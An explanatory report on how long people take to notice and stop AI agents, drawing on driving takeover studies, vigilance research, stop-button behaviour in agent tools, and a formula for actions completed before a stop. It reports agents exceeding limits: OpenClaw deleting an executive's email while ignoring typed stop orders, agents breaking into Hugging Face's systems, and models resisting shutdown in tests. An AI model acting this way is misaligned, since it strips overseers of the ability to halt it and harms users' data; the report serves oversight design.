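The alarm is the most important difference between these drivers and someone using an AI agent. Of the 520 averages that Zhang and colleagues collected, 486 came from conditions with a takeover request. When an agent deletes the wrong folder, there is usually no warning, and the time a person then needs to notice is studied separately. Even with an alarm, drivers in experiments have advantages that an agent's user lacks. They know that the researcher will test them, and many had practised minutes earlier, because in 92 of the 129 studies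 the same person went through several conditions. They are also sitting at the controls, as the regulation requires on real roads, while an agent's user is free to leave the room.

A driver who looks up sees a road like thousands they have seen before and can take in an obstacle at a glance, whereas an agent's user has to read a record of what the agent has done, and the error may be anywhere in it. Suppose, for illustration, that a person needs two seconds to skim each action. In everyday coding, one request in ten reaches 30 actions, which would take a minute to read, and one in a hundred reaches 113, which would take almost four minutes. No driving experiment includes a comparable reading task, and a seven-second deadline would be too short for it.

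Drivers can also use responses they have practised for years, steering and braking, and in most scenarios they clearly need to do one of these. An agent's user must first decide whether anything is wrong, since an odd-looking command may be a sensible step in a plan. The user can then stop the agent, correct it or let it finish, and stopping it partway through a job may leave files half changed.

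Other differences make stopping an agent easier than taking over a car. A driver may have to put down a phone, straighten up and find the pedals, and holding a device added 1.33 seconds by itself, while a developer at a keyboard only has to press one key. Drivers must also drive well after they take over, which distracted drivers did badly, but stopping an agent takes no skill after the keypress. A user who gets an alarm can stop the agent first and read later, whereas a driver on a motorway cannot safely brake to a halt before working out what is wrong. Experiments with low urgency may also make people look slower than they can be in a hurry, because drivers who had plenty of time used it.

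People who supervise agents lose this advantage if they first read back through the history, as participants in *When Should Users Check?* typically did. Reading first makes sense if most alarms are harmless, because an unnecessary stop interrupts useful work. Drivers' behaviour under generous time budgets suggests that people will also read more slowly if they cannot see a deadline, and agents rarely show one. For example, a user may not know that the next command will delete a database.

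Driving times therefore fit an agent's user only when the person is at the screen, an alarm sounds, the stop key is within reach and they have already decided to stop first and investigate afterwards. A reasonable guess is that an average user would then respond in two to four seconds, with the slowest one in 20 taking about twice as long. Nobody has tested that guess on people supervising agents. For a person who reads the record before deciding, the driving figures are at best a lower limit, and the real time depends on how much there is to read.

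The driving studies are probably a better guide to what speeds up or slows down an AI agent's user than to how many seconds the user will take. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about simulators, which can correctly show which conditions make drivers slower even though their times may be wrong for real roads. An alert with sound should reach an agent's user sooner than a line of text in a window. Practice should also help, and so should an early warning, unless it comes so early that it looks like a false alarm.

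The rule for a driver who does not respond carries over to AI agents most easily, because it does not depend on how quickly anyone reacts. An agent that halts and waits for approval already has such a fallback, and usually a safer one than the car's, since a paused program does not block a motorway. An agent that keeps working after its alarm goes unanswered has no fallback, so estimates of how much it does before a stop need to include the slowest human responses and the people who never respond.

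## How quickly do people notice an error when no alarm sounds?

People often never notice an error that an automated system makes without raising an alarm, which engineers call a silent failure. In the experiment closest to everyday work with an AI agent, programmers could check a coding agent's work for as long as they liked, and found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors that researchers had planted in it. Someone watching an agent live is less likely to notice an error, because a coding agent running quick commands writes about five times as fast as a person reads. People may notice an obvious error within a few seconds if they are looking when it appears, but an error made by an agent that nobody watches can go unnoticed for days.

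### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this in a laboratory and published his results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Each observer sat alone for two hours, watching a single pointer on a blank dial move one small step every second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer moved two steps at once, and the observer had to press a key. Observers missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and between 25% and 30% in each later half hour.

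Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. It happened even though the double step was easy to see and the observers had nothing else to do. Observers who worked in half-hour spells with breaks between them did not show the same decline, and neither did those whom Mackworth told after each signal whether they had caught it. An agent's user is rarely told which errors they have missed.

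A single agent run, often under a minute long, is usually too short for attention to fade as it did in Mackworth's clock test. An agent's log also stays on the screen, whereas the clock's double step was over in a second. But Mackworth's observers knew exactly what to look for, and an agent's error can look just like a correct command.

Attention is more likely to fade over weeks of good results. *Looks Fine to Me* reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, conducted before its experiment. One described checking the system's work at first and then giving up: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started checking again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on a similar process in driving, in which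 drivers who only monitor the car have too little to do and so become less alert and slower to react.

### Silent failures in cars

A car that fails silently does not alert the driver to take over. It may overlook a pedestrian, or plan a path that hits one, and keep driving as usual. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *From Awareness to Intent*, the crashes of a Tesla in Florida in 2016 and an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. They argue that silent failures are probably more common than announced ones in Level 2 cars, where the driver is supposed to watch the road at all times.

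Most takeover times in the previous section come from experiments with an alarm. The later meta-regression found that an alert cuts takeover time by about 65%, which suggests that drivers without one would take nearly three times as long. Applying that ratio to the 2.7-second average from Zhang and colleagues gives almost eight seconds between the hazard's appearance and the driver's first action. This estimate is rough because the two analyses pooled different studies, and it leaves out drivers who never reacted.

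*Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a literature review, cites an experiment in which drivers detected 49% of hazards when they had six seconds to take over and 29% when they had three. These drivers knew that they had to take control, so they would probably have detected fewer hazards without any prompt. According to the review, many people in such studies were looking at the road and still failed to avoid a pedestrian.

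Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Louw and colleagues in which a lane-keeping system failed silently. Drivers who were busy with something else responded more slowly and left their lane more often. In another experiment they cite, by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving by hand.

Some drivers may notice a failure and decide that it doesn't matter. In the simulator study *Under pressure*, drivers did a word search while the car drove itself. Six took control after a silent failure of the turn signals and nine after a failure that the car's screen made obvious, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. After the silent failure, 32 drivers went back to their word search, so the six who took control were at most about one in five. Missing turn signals do not put a car in immediate danger, and some of the others may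 have seen the problem and trusted the car to handle it. The number of people who act is therefore a minimum for the number who noticed.

As in the experiments with alarms, participants expect a test, which probably makes them look more alert than drivers on the road. George and colleagues put 24 drivers in a simulator in which the car overtook slower traffic on a country road. In every automated drive, the car followed a path that would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. Each participant went through eight such drives of about 103 seconds, after a warning that the system might cause collisions. The design works well for the study's purpose, which was to find out how much control the drivers felt they had, but it would be a poor way to estimate notice times in ordinary driving, where a failure may come after months without one.

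*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* describes the dilemma behind such designs. Researchers need many repetitions to measure an average reliably, but drivers who keep meeting the same few failures get better at handling them. The study therefore varied how quickly the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing, which is the driving equivalent of the time to harm. Anyone who plants errors in an agent's work to time how quickly its user notices them faces the same dilemma.

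Wang and colleagues tested a remedy that could also help an agent's user. Their 48 drivers each experienced six silent failures, and most of the drivers saw extra information projected onto the windscreen. One version drew boxes around the objects the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was one the car had missed. Another version drew the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds. The boxes did most to improve drivers' awareness of the situation, and drivers with better awareness took over better. A coding agent could similarly display the folder it has identified as its working folder and the files it is about to change. The developer in the invented folder example could then have compared the displayed path with her request before the first deletion.

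### Reading more slowly than the agent writes

Without such a display, the user has to find the error in the agent's log. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of 190 studies, *How many words do we read per minute?*, found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a person reads about 30 words in the 7.6 seconds that a typical Codex step takes when the tool is quick.

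The agent's median step of 214 tokens is roughly 160 words, at the usual estimate of three-quarters of a word per token. A person would need about 40 seconds to read them. Each step also brings in about 875 tokens of new input, much of it presumably output from tools, which would take nearly three minutes more to read.

Someone who reads every word the model writes, in order, falls 33 seconds further behind with each step. If the agent makes a mistake in its tenth step, the reader reaches it about five and a half minutes later, when the agent could have completed another 43 steps. Over a whole request, which includes long waits for tools, the reader falls behind much more slowly. At 8.8 median-length steps in 4.3 minutes, the agent writes about 330 words a minute, so a quick reader could almost keep up.

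Code takes longer to check than prose. *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, a 2006 book from the software company SmartBear, drew on a study of reviews at Cisco and advised programmers to review no more than about 500 lines an hour. If a line of code takes ten tokens, a model that writes 61 tokens a second produces 100 lines in 16 seconds. A programmer reviewing them at the maximum recommended speed takes 12 minutes, 44 times as long.

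People who supervise an agent don't read everything it outputs. Much of the tool output consists of files the agent has opened, which the user may already know, and some products hide the model's reasoning. People skim, which works when the error looks odd on its own, like a folder name that doesn't belong in a list of old builds. Skimming works much less well when the person has to compare a line with something said earlier, such as a condition in their own request. Hiding text saves reading time but may also hide the line that would have revealed the error.

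### Programmers who checked and still missed the error

*Looks Fine to Me* tested which errors people find when reading speed is not the limit. The 36 participants each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it contained an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it contained a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers planted these "seeded" errors, so they knew exactly where each one was. Participants had to pass the checks before handing in a function, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic behaviour.

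Participants easily spotted the obvious defects but fixed only 39% of the silent ones. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did more checking than the required minimum. Most misses happened after they had begun this extra checking, as the table shows.

| How far the participant got | Tasks, out of 71 |
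|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that result | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without passing through all these stages. In 23 tasks, the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One function had to add up a member's charges, but a seeded defect made it ignore refunds. Rerunning the example would not reveal that, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, the participant had a result on screen that exposed the defect but did not see what it meant.

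Some defects were much easier to find than others. People fixed 75% of the defects in the charges task and 8% of those in another. The share of silent defects fixed also rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so regular users may be no better at noticing the tools' errors.

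The study measured how long each task took, but not when participants noticed the defect. Tasks averaged 10.8 minutes when participants recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Longer checking probably helps people find defects, but finding one also makes a task longer, because the person has to correct the code and test it again. The 10.8 minutes also include writing the request and waiting for the agent, so participants who recognised the defect must have noticed it in less time than that on average. The others still had not noticed it when the task ended.

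After three tasks, participants were told how well their solutions had worked, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked no more often, but chose better checks and understood the results better. Practice may explain part of this, though feedback also kept up performance in Mackworth's experiment. The warning effect of an obvious defect wore off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

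These programmers reviewed finished code, which did nothing while they thought, but an agent that deletes files or sends messages keeps working during the review. The 39% is probably too optimistic for live supervision of errors this subtle, and too pessimistic for obvious errors such as a wrong folder name.

### How long people wait before stepping in

People watching someone else work may also wait a while before acting on a suspected problem. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared when people and language models stepped in during a teaching task. Twenty-five people tutored a "student", a small language model whose written reasoning on brain teasers the researchers had recorded in advance. The tutors uncovered the text 50 characters at a time and could step in once, at any point, with a written message.

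People stepped in on 74% of the problems, after reading 74% of the text on average. Four larger language models in the same role stepped in on 94% of the problems, after 24% of the text. But the models also stepped in needlessly more often, on 72% of the problems that the student would have solved alone, compared with 37% for people.

A tutor has a good reason to wait that an agent's supervisor lacks, since a student may learn by finding the mistake alone. Waiting also had no penalty here, because the text stayed still until the tutor asked for more. Teo and colleagues measured position in the text, not seconds, so their figures can't be used as notice times. A second group, who read the whole text before choosing the best moment to step in, picked a point about 63% of the way through, so most of the delay in the first group seems to have been deliberate. If agents' users also like to see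 where the work is going before they interrupt, part of what looks like slow noticing is a long response time.

Agents' errors tend to come long before the visible failure. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Claude, a language model, read the record of each run and marked the first error that led to the failure. The median error came 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In a 30-step run, a person who waited for the visible failure would notice the error about 20 steps after it happened, or two and a half minutes at the pace of a coding agent running quick commands.

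In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, so a careful reader could often have caught it. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the evidence. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined only runs that failed, which leaves out the runs in which agents recovered, so these figures can't be compared directly with the finding by Duan and colleagues that agents resolved more than half of their errors without outside help.

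One of their examples shows how easy an error can be to miss. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then waited 81 turns for a reply, until the run ended after 22 minutes. The mistake was plain in a few early lines, but after that the agent only reported, over and over, that it was still waiting, which someone glancing at the screen could easily take for normal behavior.

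### Checking back on an unattended agent

When nobody is watching, the notice time depends mostly on when the person next looks. Suppose they check every $c$ minutes, and each check has a probability $q$ of revealing an error that the agent has already made. The error falls on average halfway between two checks, so the first check comes $c/2$ minutes later. Every failed check adds another $c$ minutes, and the expected number of failed checks is $(1-q)/q$. The expected notice time is therefore

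$$\bar{n} = \frac{c}{2} + c\,\frac{1-q}{q} = c\left(\frac{1}{q} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

A person who looks every ten minutes and never misses anything notices an error after five minutes on average. With the 39% success rate from *Looks Fine to Me*, the average rises to about 20 minutes, and with the 8% rate from its hardest task, it rises to two hours. These averages assume that every check has the same chance of catching the error. But most participants who missed a defect were confident that the code was right, so a second look by the same person is probably less likely to catch it than the first. Many runs would also end, with all the damage done, before the person noticed.

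By the same formula, checking twice as often halves the notice time for any error. Raising the success rate from 39% to 78%, for instance with a display that makes errors easier to see, cuts the notice time by about 60%, from 20 minutes to under eight. For a user who already catches nearly everything, only more frequent checks will help much.

The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems carried out about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July 2026 and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, when the security team cut their access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That is about 163 actions an hour across many agents.

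### Seeing a problem without stopping it

Even a person who notices an error at once may not stop it. Perez describes a case at Davis station, near Boston, where anyone could have stopped the escalator by pressing a marked red button. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of the escalator, and his shirt caught in the moving steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly and went on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that about 12 people walked past before one of them called the emergency services, roughly 18 minutes after the fall.

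These riders saw the man within seconds, so nearly all of the delay was response time, in the terms used for agents. Some may have thought he was drunk or asleep. The two who pulled at him evidently understood that he needed help, but they tried to free him by hand while the steps kept moving. People in a hurry may not think of a button they have never used.

After the death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and this time someone stopped it within about two minutes, Perez reports. According to WHDH (2026), a Boston television station, the person who pressed the button was just ahead of her on the escalator, and the woman injured her hand. The campaign and the news coverage of the first case may well have helped, but these are only two events, and in the second a potential rescuer was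 already close to the victim.

Knowing where the button is should save time. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) tells riders to look for the emergency buttons, at the top and bottom, as they approach the escalator. Operators do not always want the buttons to be conspicuous, because an abrupt stop can make people fall. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its buttons for fear of pranks, and ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled when clothing caught in an escalator.

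Unlike bystanders, professionals have training and a duty to act, but they also fail to stop. Pilots call an approach to landing unstable when, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high shortly before the runway. They are then required to do a go-around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing away and trying again. Only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites, even though pilots have the instruments, the authority and an explicit rule. Presumably most of the other 97% end in an ordinary landing, so pilots learn that carrying on usually works, while a go-around takes extra time and fuel.

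An agent's user faces a similar choice on a smaller scale. A rule set in advance, such as stopping the agent at once if it deletes anything outside a named folder, would save the user from having to decide in the moment. Aviation's experience suggests that such a rule will not be enough by itself, since the industry has responded to missed go-arounds with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

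## What keeps running after someone gives the stop command?

A stop command usually keeps an agent from starting anything new but often doesn't affect what it has already started. A background command, a request already on its way to another company's server, or a sub-agent with its own loop can continue for seconds or hours. If the stop is an ordinary typed message, the agent may also keep taking new actions. Product documentation explains which parts of a system a stop affects but seldom gives a time in seconds. Anyone estimating how long a stop takes to work therefore has to start from what was running when the person gave the command.

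### Pressing a button and typing "stop"

A stop button acts on the program that runs the agent's loop, called the harness in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). The harness ends the loop regardless of what the model would have done next. A typed message normally goes to the model, which has to treat it as an order that overrides the task and then stop. This is the same model that has just made the mistake, and in some tests, models have resisted attempts to shut them down.

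OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can direct from chat apps, accepts both kinds of stop in the same text box. According to OpenClaw's *Slash commands*, its program handles commands that begin with a slash, so typing /stop works like a button. The program also acts directly on certain plain words and sends other messages to the model.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment at Meta, typed the wrong kind of stop command to the AI agent OpenClaw. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces her account on his blog and describes her screenshot of the chat. After using the agent on a small test inbox, Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real one and to do nothing until she told it to. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program shortens the conversation so far to make room for more. Yue's instruction to wait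 was lost during compaction, and the agent began to clear the inbox. One of its commands carried the note "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15".

At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. She later told the agent that it had not stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026).

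The chat shows times only to the minute, so one to three minutes passed between Yue's first order to stop and her last, not counting her run to the computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. All these accounts rely on Yue's own posts, though the screenshot supports her on the timing.

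OpenClaw did have a stop that bypassed the model, but Yue's words probably did not trigger it. At the time, it worked only when the entire message was /stop or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. The old list appears in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change that added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". A bare "stop" would probably have ended the run, while "STOP OPENCLAW" went to the model as an ordinary message. Another of the agent's notes, about looping until it had cleared everything old, suggests that single commands were processing many emails. If so, the model could not have read each of Yue's messages until such a command finished.

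Within days, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that also accepted "do not do that", trailing exclamation marks and stop words in other languages. The new phrases cover all three of Yue's orders, so her post probably prompted the change. The match is still strict. "Stop deleting my emails" matches none of the phrases in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, and by default the program passes such a message to the model with its next query. "Wait" is no longer on the list either, perhaps because people type it for other reasons. A stop button is useful because no list can cover everything a person might write in a panic.

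### Keys and buttons that stop less than they seem to

In the workplace chat service Slack, users can click a stop button while an agent is writing. Slack then halts the message on the screen and notifies the app behind the agent. According to Slack's *agent_session_stopped*, the app has to stop any work in progress. If its developers did not program it to do so, the text would stop appearing while the work continued. The user's only clue would be the session's status, which does not change until the app changes it.

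The same key can also do different things on different screens. Esc interrupts a working agent in Claude Code. But in the list of background sessions, Esc only closes the list, and the sessions keep running, according to Anthropic's *Agent view*. Cognition's *Keyboard shortcuts* says that in the coding agent Devin, Esc cancels the main agent while it works. In Devin's sub-agent panel, though, Esc only goes back or closes the panel, and the user has to press x to cancel a sub-agent. A person in a hurry could press Esc, see the panel disappear and believe that the work had stopped.

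The table shows what several actions do in Claude Code, mostly according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*.

| What the user does | The model | The running command |
|---|---|---|
| Types a message and presses Enter | reads it once the running tool calls finish | runs to its end |
| Types a message and presses Ctrl+Enter | reads it without waiting | moves to the background and keeps running, if it can |
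| Presses Esc | stops | stops |
| Presses Esc in the list of background sessions | carries on | keeps running |
| Exits the program | stops | stops, along with background commands |

Ctrl+Enter is the shortcut most likely to mislead users. If a user types "stop deleting those files" and presses it, the model receives the message immediately, but the delete command keeps running in the background until the model or the user ends it. When a user presses Esc, Claude Code sends any messages still queued as soon as the turn ends, so an old request to continue with the next folder would start the agent working again.

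### Commands in the background

Agents often start commands, such as a test server or a long build, without waiting for them to finish. A background command can keep running after the turn that started it, so interrupting the agent's next turn may not stop it. In Claude Code, the user can type /tasks to see everything running in the background and stop each item, or exit the program.

When a command exceeds its time limit, Claude Code normally moves it to the background automatically instead of ending it. In a session on the user's own computer, the command can then run indefinitely, so a user at the screen can't rely on the time limit as a safety stop. In an unattended session, Anthropic has Claude Code stop background commands at their time limit, which makes sense because nobody is present to notice a command that is still running.

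Exiting is a more thorough way to stop. On macOS and Linux, it also ends processes that have detached from the shell that started them, though Anthropic doesn't promise this on Windows. OpenClaw's documentation, by contrast, tells users to end a background process by asking the agent to run a kill command, so stopping again depends on the model carrying out a typed request.

Automatic monitors have a similar difficulty with commands that are still running. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, trained a monitor to halt runs that were likely to fail. At each step the monitor reads the agent's history, including the result of the latest tool call, and checks for warning signs. One possible sign is that the agent has repeated an earlier action and the call has failed. The monitor keeps a score $E_t$, which starts at 1 and changes at every step $t$:

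$$E_t = E_{t-1}\cdot\frac{e^{\lambda X_t}}{1-p_0+p_0e^{\lambda}}$$

Here $X_t$ is 1 if the warning signs are present and 0 if not, $p_0$ is roughly how often they appear in runs that need no help, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly each sign counts. The monitor intervenes when the score reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ limits the risk of a false alarm. With the illustrative values $p_0=0.1$, $\lambda=2$ and $\alpha=0.05$, each warning multiplies the score by 4.5 and each quiet step multiplies it by 0.6. The monitor then intervenes at a score of 20, which two warnings in a row are just enough to reach.

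In a test on software bugs with a small model, the monitor cut the number of tokens by about a third, but it also intervened in 14% of the runs that needed no intervention. It suits runs that go wrong gradually. Because it acts only after a tool returns its result, it can't interrupt a single command that deletes thousands of files, and with the settings above it would let at least one more step run.

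### Requests to other services

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for sending requests from the agent's program to a tool's server. The protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that the program cancel a request by sending a notice that identifies it, and that the server then stop the work and send no reply. The server may ignore the notice if it has already finished or cannot cancel the request.

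A cancellation notice can also arrive too late, because it takes time to cross the network and the server may finish first. The agent's program should then ignore any reply. Suppose an agent asks a server to delete a customer's account and the user presses stop half a second later. The server may or may not have deleted the account, and the user's screen could look the same either way. The standard recommends that applications show when someone has requested a cancellation, but that doesn't show whether the work stopped, so the only way to find out is to look up the account.

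Even when the notice arrives in time, whether a tool stops early depends on how its developer wrote it. The MCP Ruby SDK's *Cancellation*, part of the documentation of a toolkit for building MCP servers, describes cancellation as "cooperative". The toolkit passes the tool a signal that long-running code should check from time to time so that it can exit early, but it doesn't force the code to stop. A tool that never checks will run to its end, and the server then withholds the result if it has registered the cancellation.

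Time limits help somewhat. The Model Context Protocol recommends that programs set one for every request and enforce a maximum even when the server keeps reporting progress. But when the time is up, the program sends the same kind of cancellation, with the same uncertainty about whether the work has stopped.

### Stopping an agent that has started other agents

Stopping an agent does not automatically stop the sub-agents it has started. Recursive shutdown also stops every sub-agent, any agents those have started, and so on. It is safer to stop the coordinating agent's loop first, because if its sub-agents stop while it is still running, it may treat their lack of response as a failure and start replacements.

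OpenClaw's /stop is recursive. It ends the current run, clears the messages waiting for that session and stops the sub-agents that the run started. OpenClaw's reply includes the number of sub-agents stopped, so a user who knows that ten were working and reads that seven have stopped knows to look for the other three. In Claude Code, when the main agent is waiting for a sub-agent, the background commands that the sub-agent started end when it ends or is interrupted.

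Other tools leave it to the developer to extend a stop to nested agents. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes a framework in which an urgent message cancels the current agent at a "safe point" but, by default, doesn't cancel its nested agents. If the developer adds a time limit, five seconds in the example, the framework waits that long for a safe point and then immediately cancels the current agent and its nested agents. A developer who neither sets a time limit nor separately turns on cancellation for nested agents may stop a coordinator while its workers continue. By the earlier estimate, ten such workers running quick commands would complete about 95 actions a minute.

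Recursive shutdown also needs someone with control over every agent involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation runs entirely, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet that nobody governs as a whole. In a shared system, a company can stop its own agent but not a supplier's agent that is already working on the company's request. Perez also notes that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

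When agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, its security team cut them off without knowing who was behind them, and OpenAI took four more days to trace them to its own agents, Perez writes. Hugging Face could protect its own systems, but it could not have stopped agents that belonged to somebody else, and it did not know whom to contact. Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm. Among the incidents where a stop was possible but absent, those involving agents mostly lacked the technical means, while those involving economic or informational harm mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority.

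### Stopping at once or in a controlled way

Designers of industrial machinery use three stop categories. Category 0 cuts the power at once and lets the machine coast to a stop. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt under power and then cuts the power. Category 2 halts the machine the same way but leaves the power on so that it can start again. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses whichever is safer for that machine. A heavy spinning drum, for instance, may stop sooner with powered brakes than with the power off.

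Agents have rough equivalents. When Yue killed every process on her computer, she in effect cut the power. The CloudWeGo example is a controlled halt with a deadline, after which the framework stops waiting for a safe point. An agent that pauses but keeps its session open for the next instruction resembles a machine that has halted with the power on.

Cutting everything off can leave work half done. If a user kills an agent after it has raised a shop's prices on the website but before it has raised them in the tills, customers will see one price online and pay another in the shop until somebody notices. Databases protect against this with transactions, which group changes so that if the agent is killed partway through, none of them take effect. A transaction in one database can't cover a change in another system, though, and ordinary file operations and emails have no such protection.

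When the running command is itself the mistake, though, waiting for it to finish makes things worse. In the invented folder example, the developer pressed stop one second into the eighth deletion, which ran for six more seconds and removed 3,000 files in total. If it deleted files at a steady rate, cancelling immediately would have saved about 2,600 of them, while a controlled halt with a five-second deadline would have saved only about 430. Always waiting for a safe point is therefore a poor default for an agent that can delete things in bulk, while an agent that updates several systems in sequence shouldn't have its running command cut off by default. The person pressing stop may not know which kind of work is under way.

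### Losing time over what to stop

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital had about 45 minutes of runaway trading while its staff tried to find the source. No AI agent was involved, but anyone who runs several agents at once could have the same problem. The facts about Knight come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

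Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In the days before, Knight had installed a new version on only seven of its eight servers because a technician missed one. The eighth server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it from sending small orders once they added up to the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. The new version reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders reached the eighth server that morning, they therefore started the old function, which kept sending small orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

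Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes, about 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost more than $460 million.

When the market opened, senior employees at Knight quickly noticed a large volume of positions building up in one account. The account held trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. The monitoring system also ran late and gave inaccurate figures under the load. Between about 8:01 am and the 9:30 opening, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails with a clue to the fault, an error reading "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody used them to diagnose the fault after the opening.

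Knight's technicians looked for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Suspecting the newest code was reasonable, but removing it left the old function in place on those servers too, and further customer orders triggered it there. The SEC's order gives no times for the separate steps, but since the staff saw the problem at the opening, most of the 45 minutes must have been response time, including the mistaken fix.

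Disconnecting the router from the market would have ended the trading without anyone having to diagnose the fault. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to do that, and Knight had no automatic limit that would have done it. The router handled about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it would also have held up legitimate customer orders, which may be why the technicians tried to repair it first. Yue had less to lose by killing every process on one Mac mini, which interrupted nobody else's work, and she did not look for the command that was deleting her email.

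## How many actions does an agent complete before a stop takes effect?

A coding agent running quick commands completes about two actions before a stop takes effect if a person is watching and an alarm sounds. It completes about nine if the person has to spot the error unaided, and between 20 and 250 if they have left the screen. These figures are calculated partly from assumed inputs. The number of actions is only a rough guide to damage, which also depends on how quickly the agent can cause harm. Someone who needs 45 seconds to stop an agent is fast enough to prevent harm that would take an hour, but not harm that would take ten seconds.

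### From seconds to actions

The overrun is roughly the action rate multiplied by the stop latency, plus any actions already under way when the agent stops starting new ones:

$$O \approx \frac{r\,L}{60} + u$$

Here $O$ is the overrun, $r$ is the number of actions per minute, and $u$ is the number of actions still running at that point. $L$ is the number of seconds during which the agent can start new actions. If a stop button ends the agent's loop at once, $L$ is the notice time plus the response time, and the take-effect time affects only actions already running. If the user types an order to stop that the model reads late or ignores, $L$ is close to the whole stop latency.

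In the invented folder example, the agent started a deletion every four seconds, or 15 a minute, and the developer pressed stop after 29 seconds. The formula gives 7.25 actions plus the one still running, which matches the eight deletions in the example.

An agent that runs quick commands spends most of its time waiting for the model, so usually no command will be running when a stop arrives. Over whole requests, however, tools took about 60% of the working time in the logs of Zhu and colleagues, and *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports between 54% and 73% for every model tested. A command would therefore be running more often than not when a stop arrives at a random moment, though often it will be a harmless one, such as a long test.

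If several agents share a mistake and one button stops them all, the overrun is the single-agent figure multiplied by the number of agents. It is larger if the person has to stop them one by one. With $N$ agents, $g$ seconds between one stop and the next, and $L$ as the time until the first agent stops, the total (leaving out actions under way) is

$$O \approx \frac{r}{60}\left(N L + g\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\right)$$

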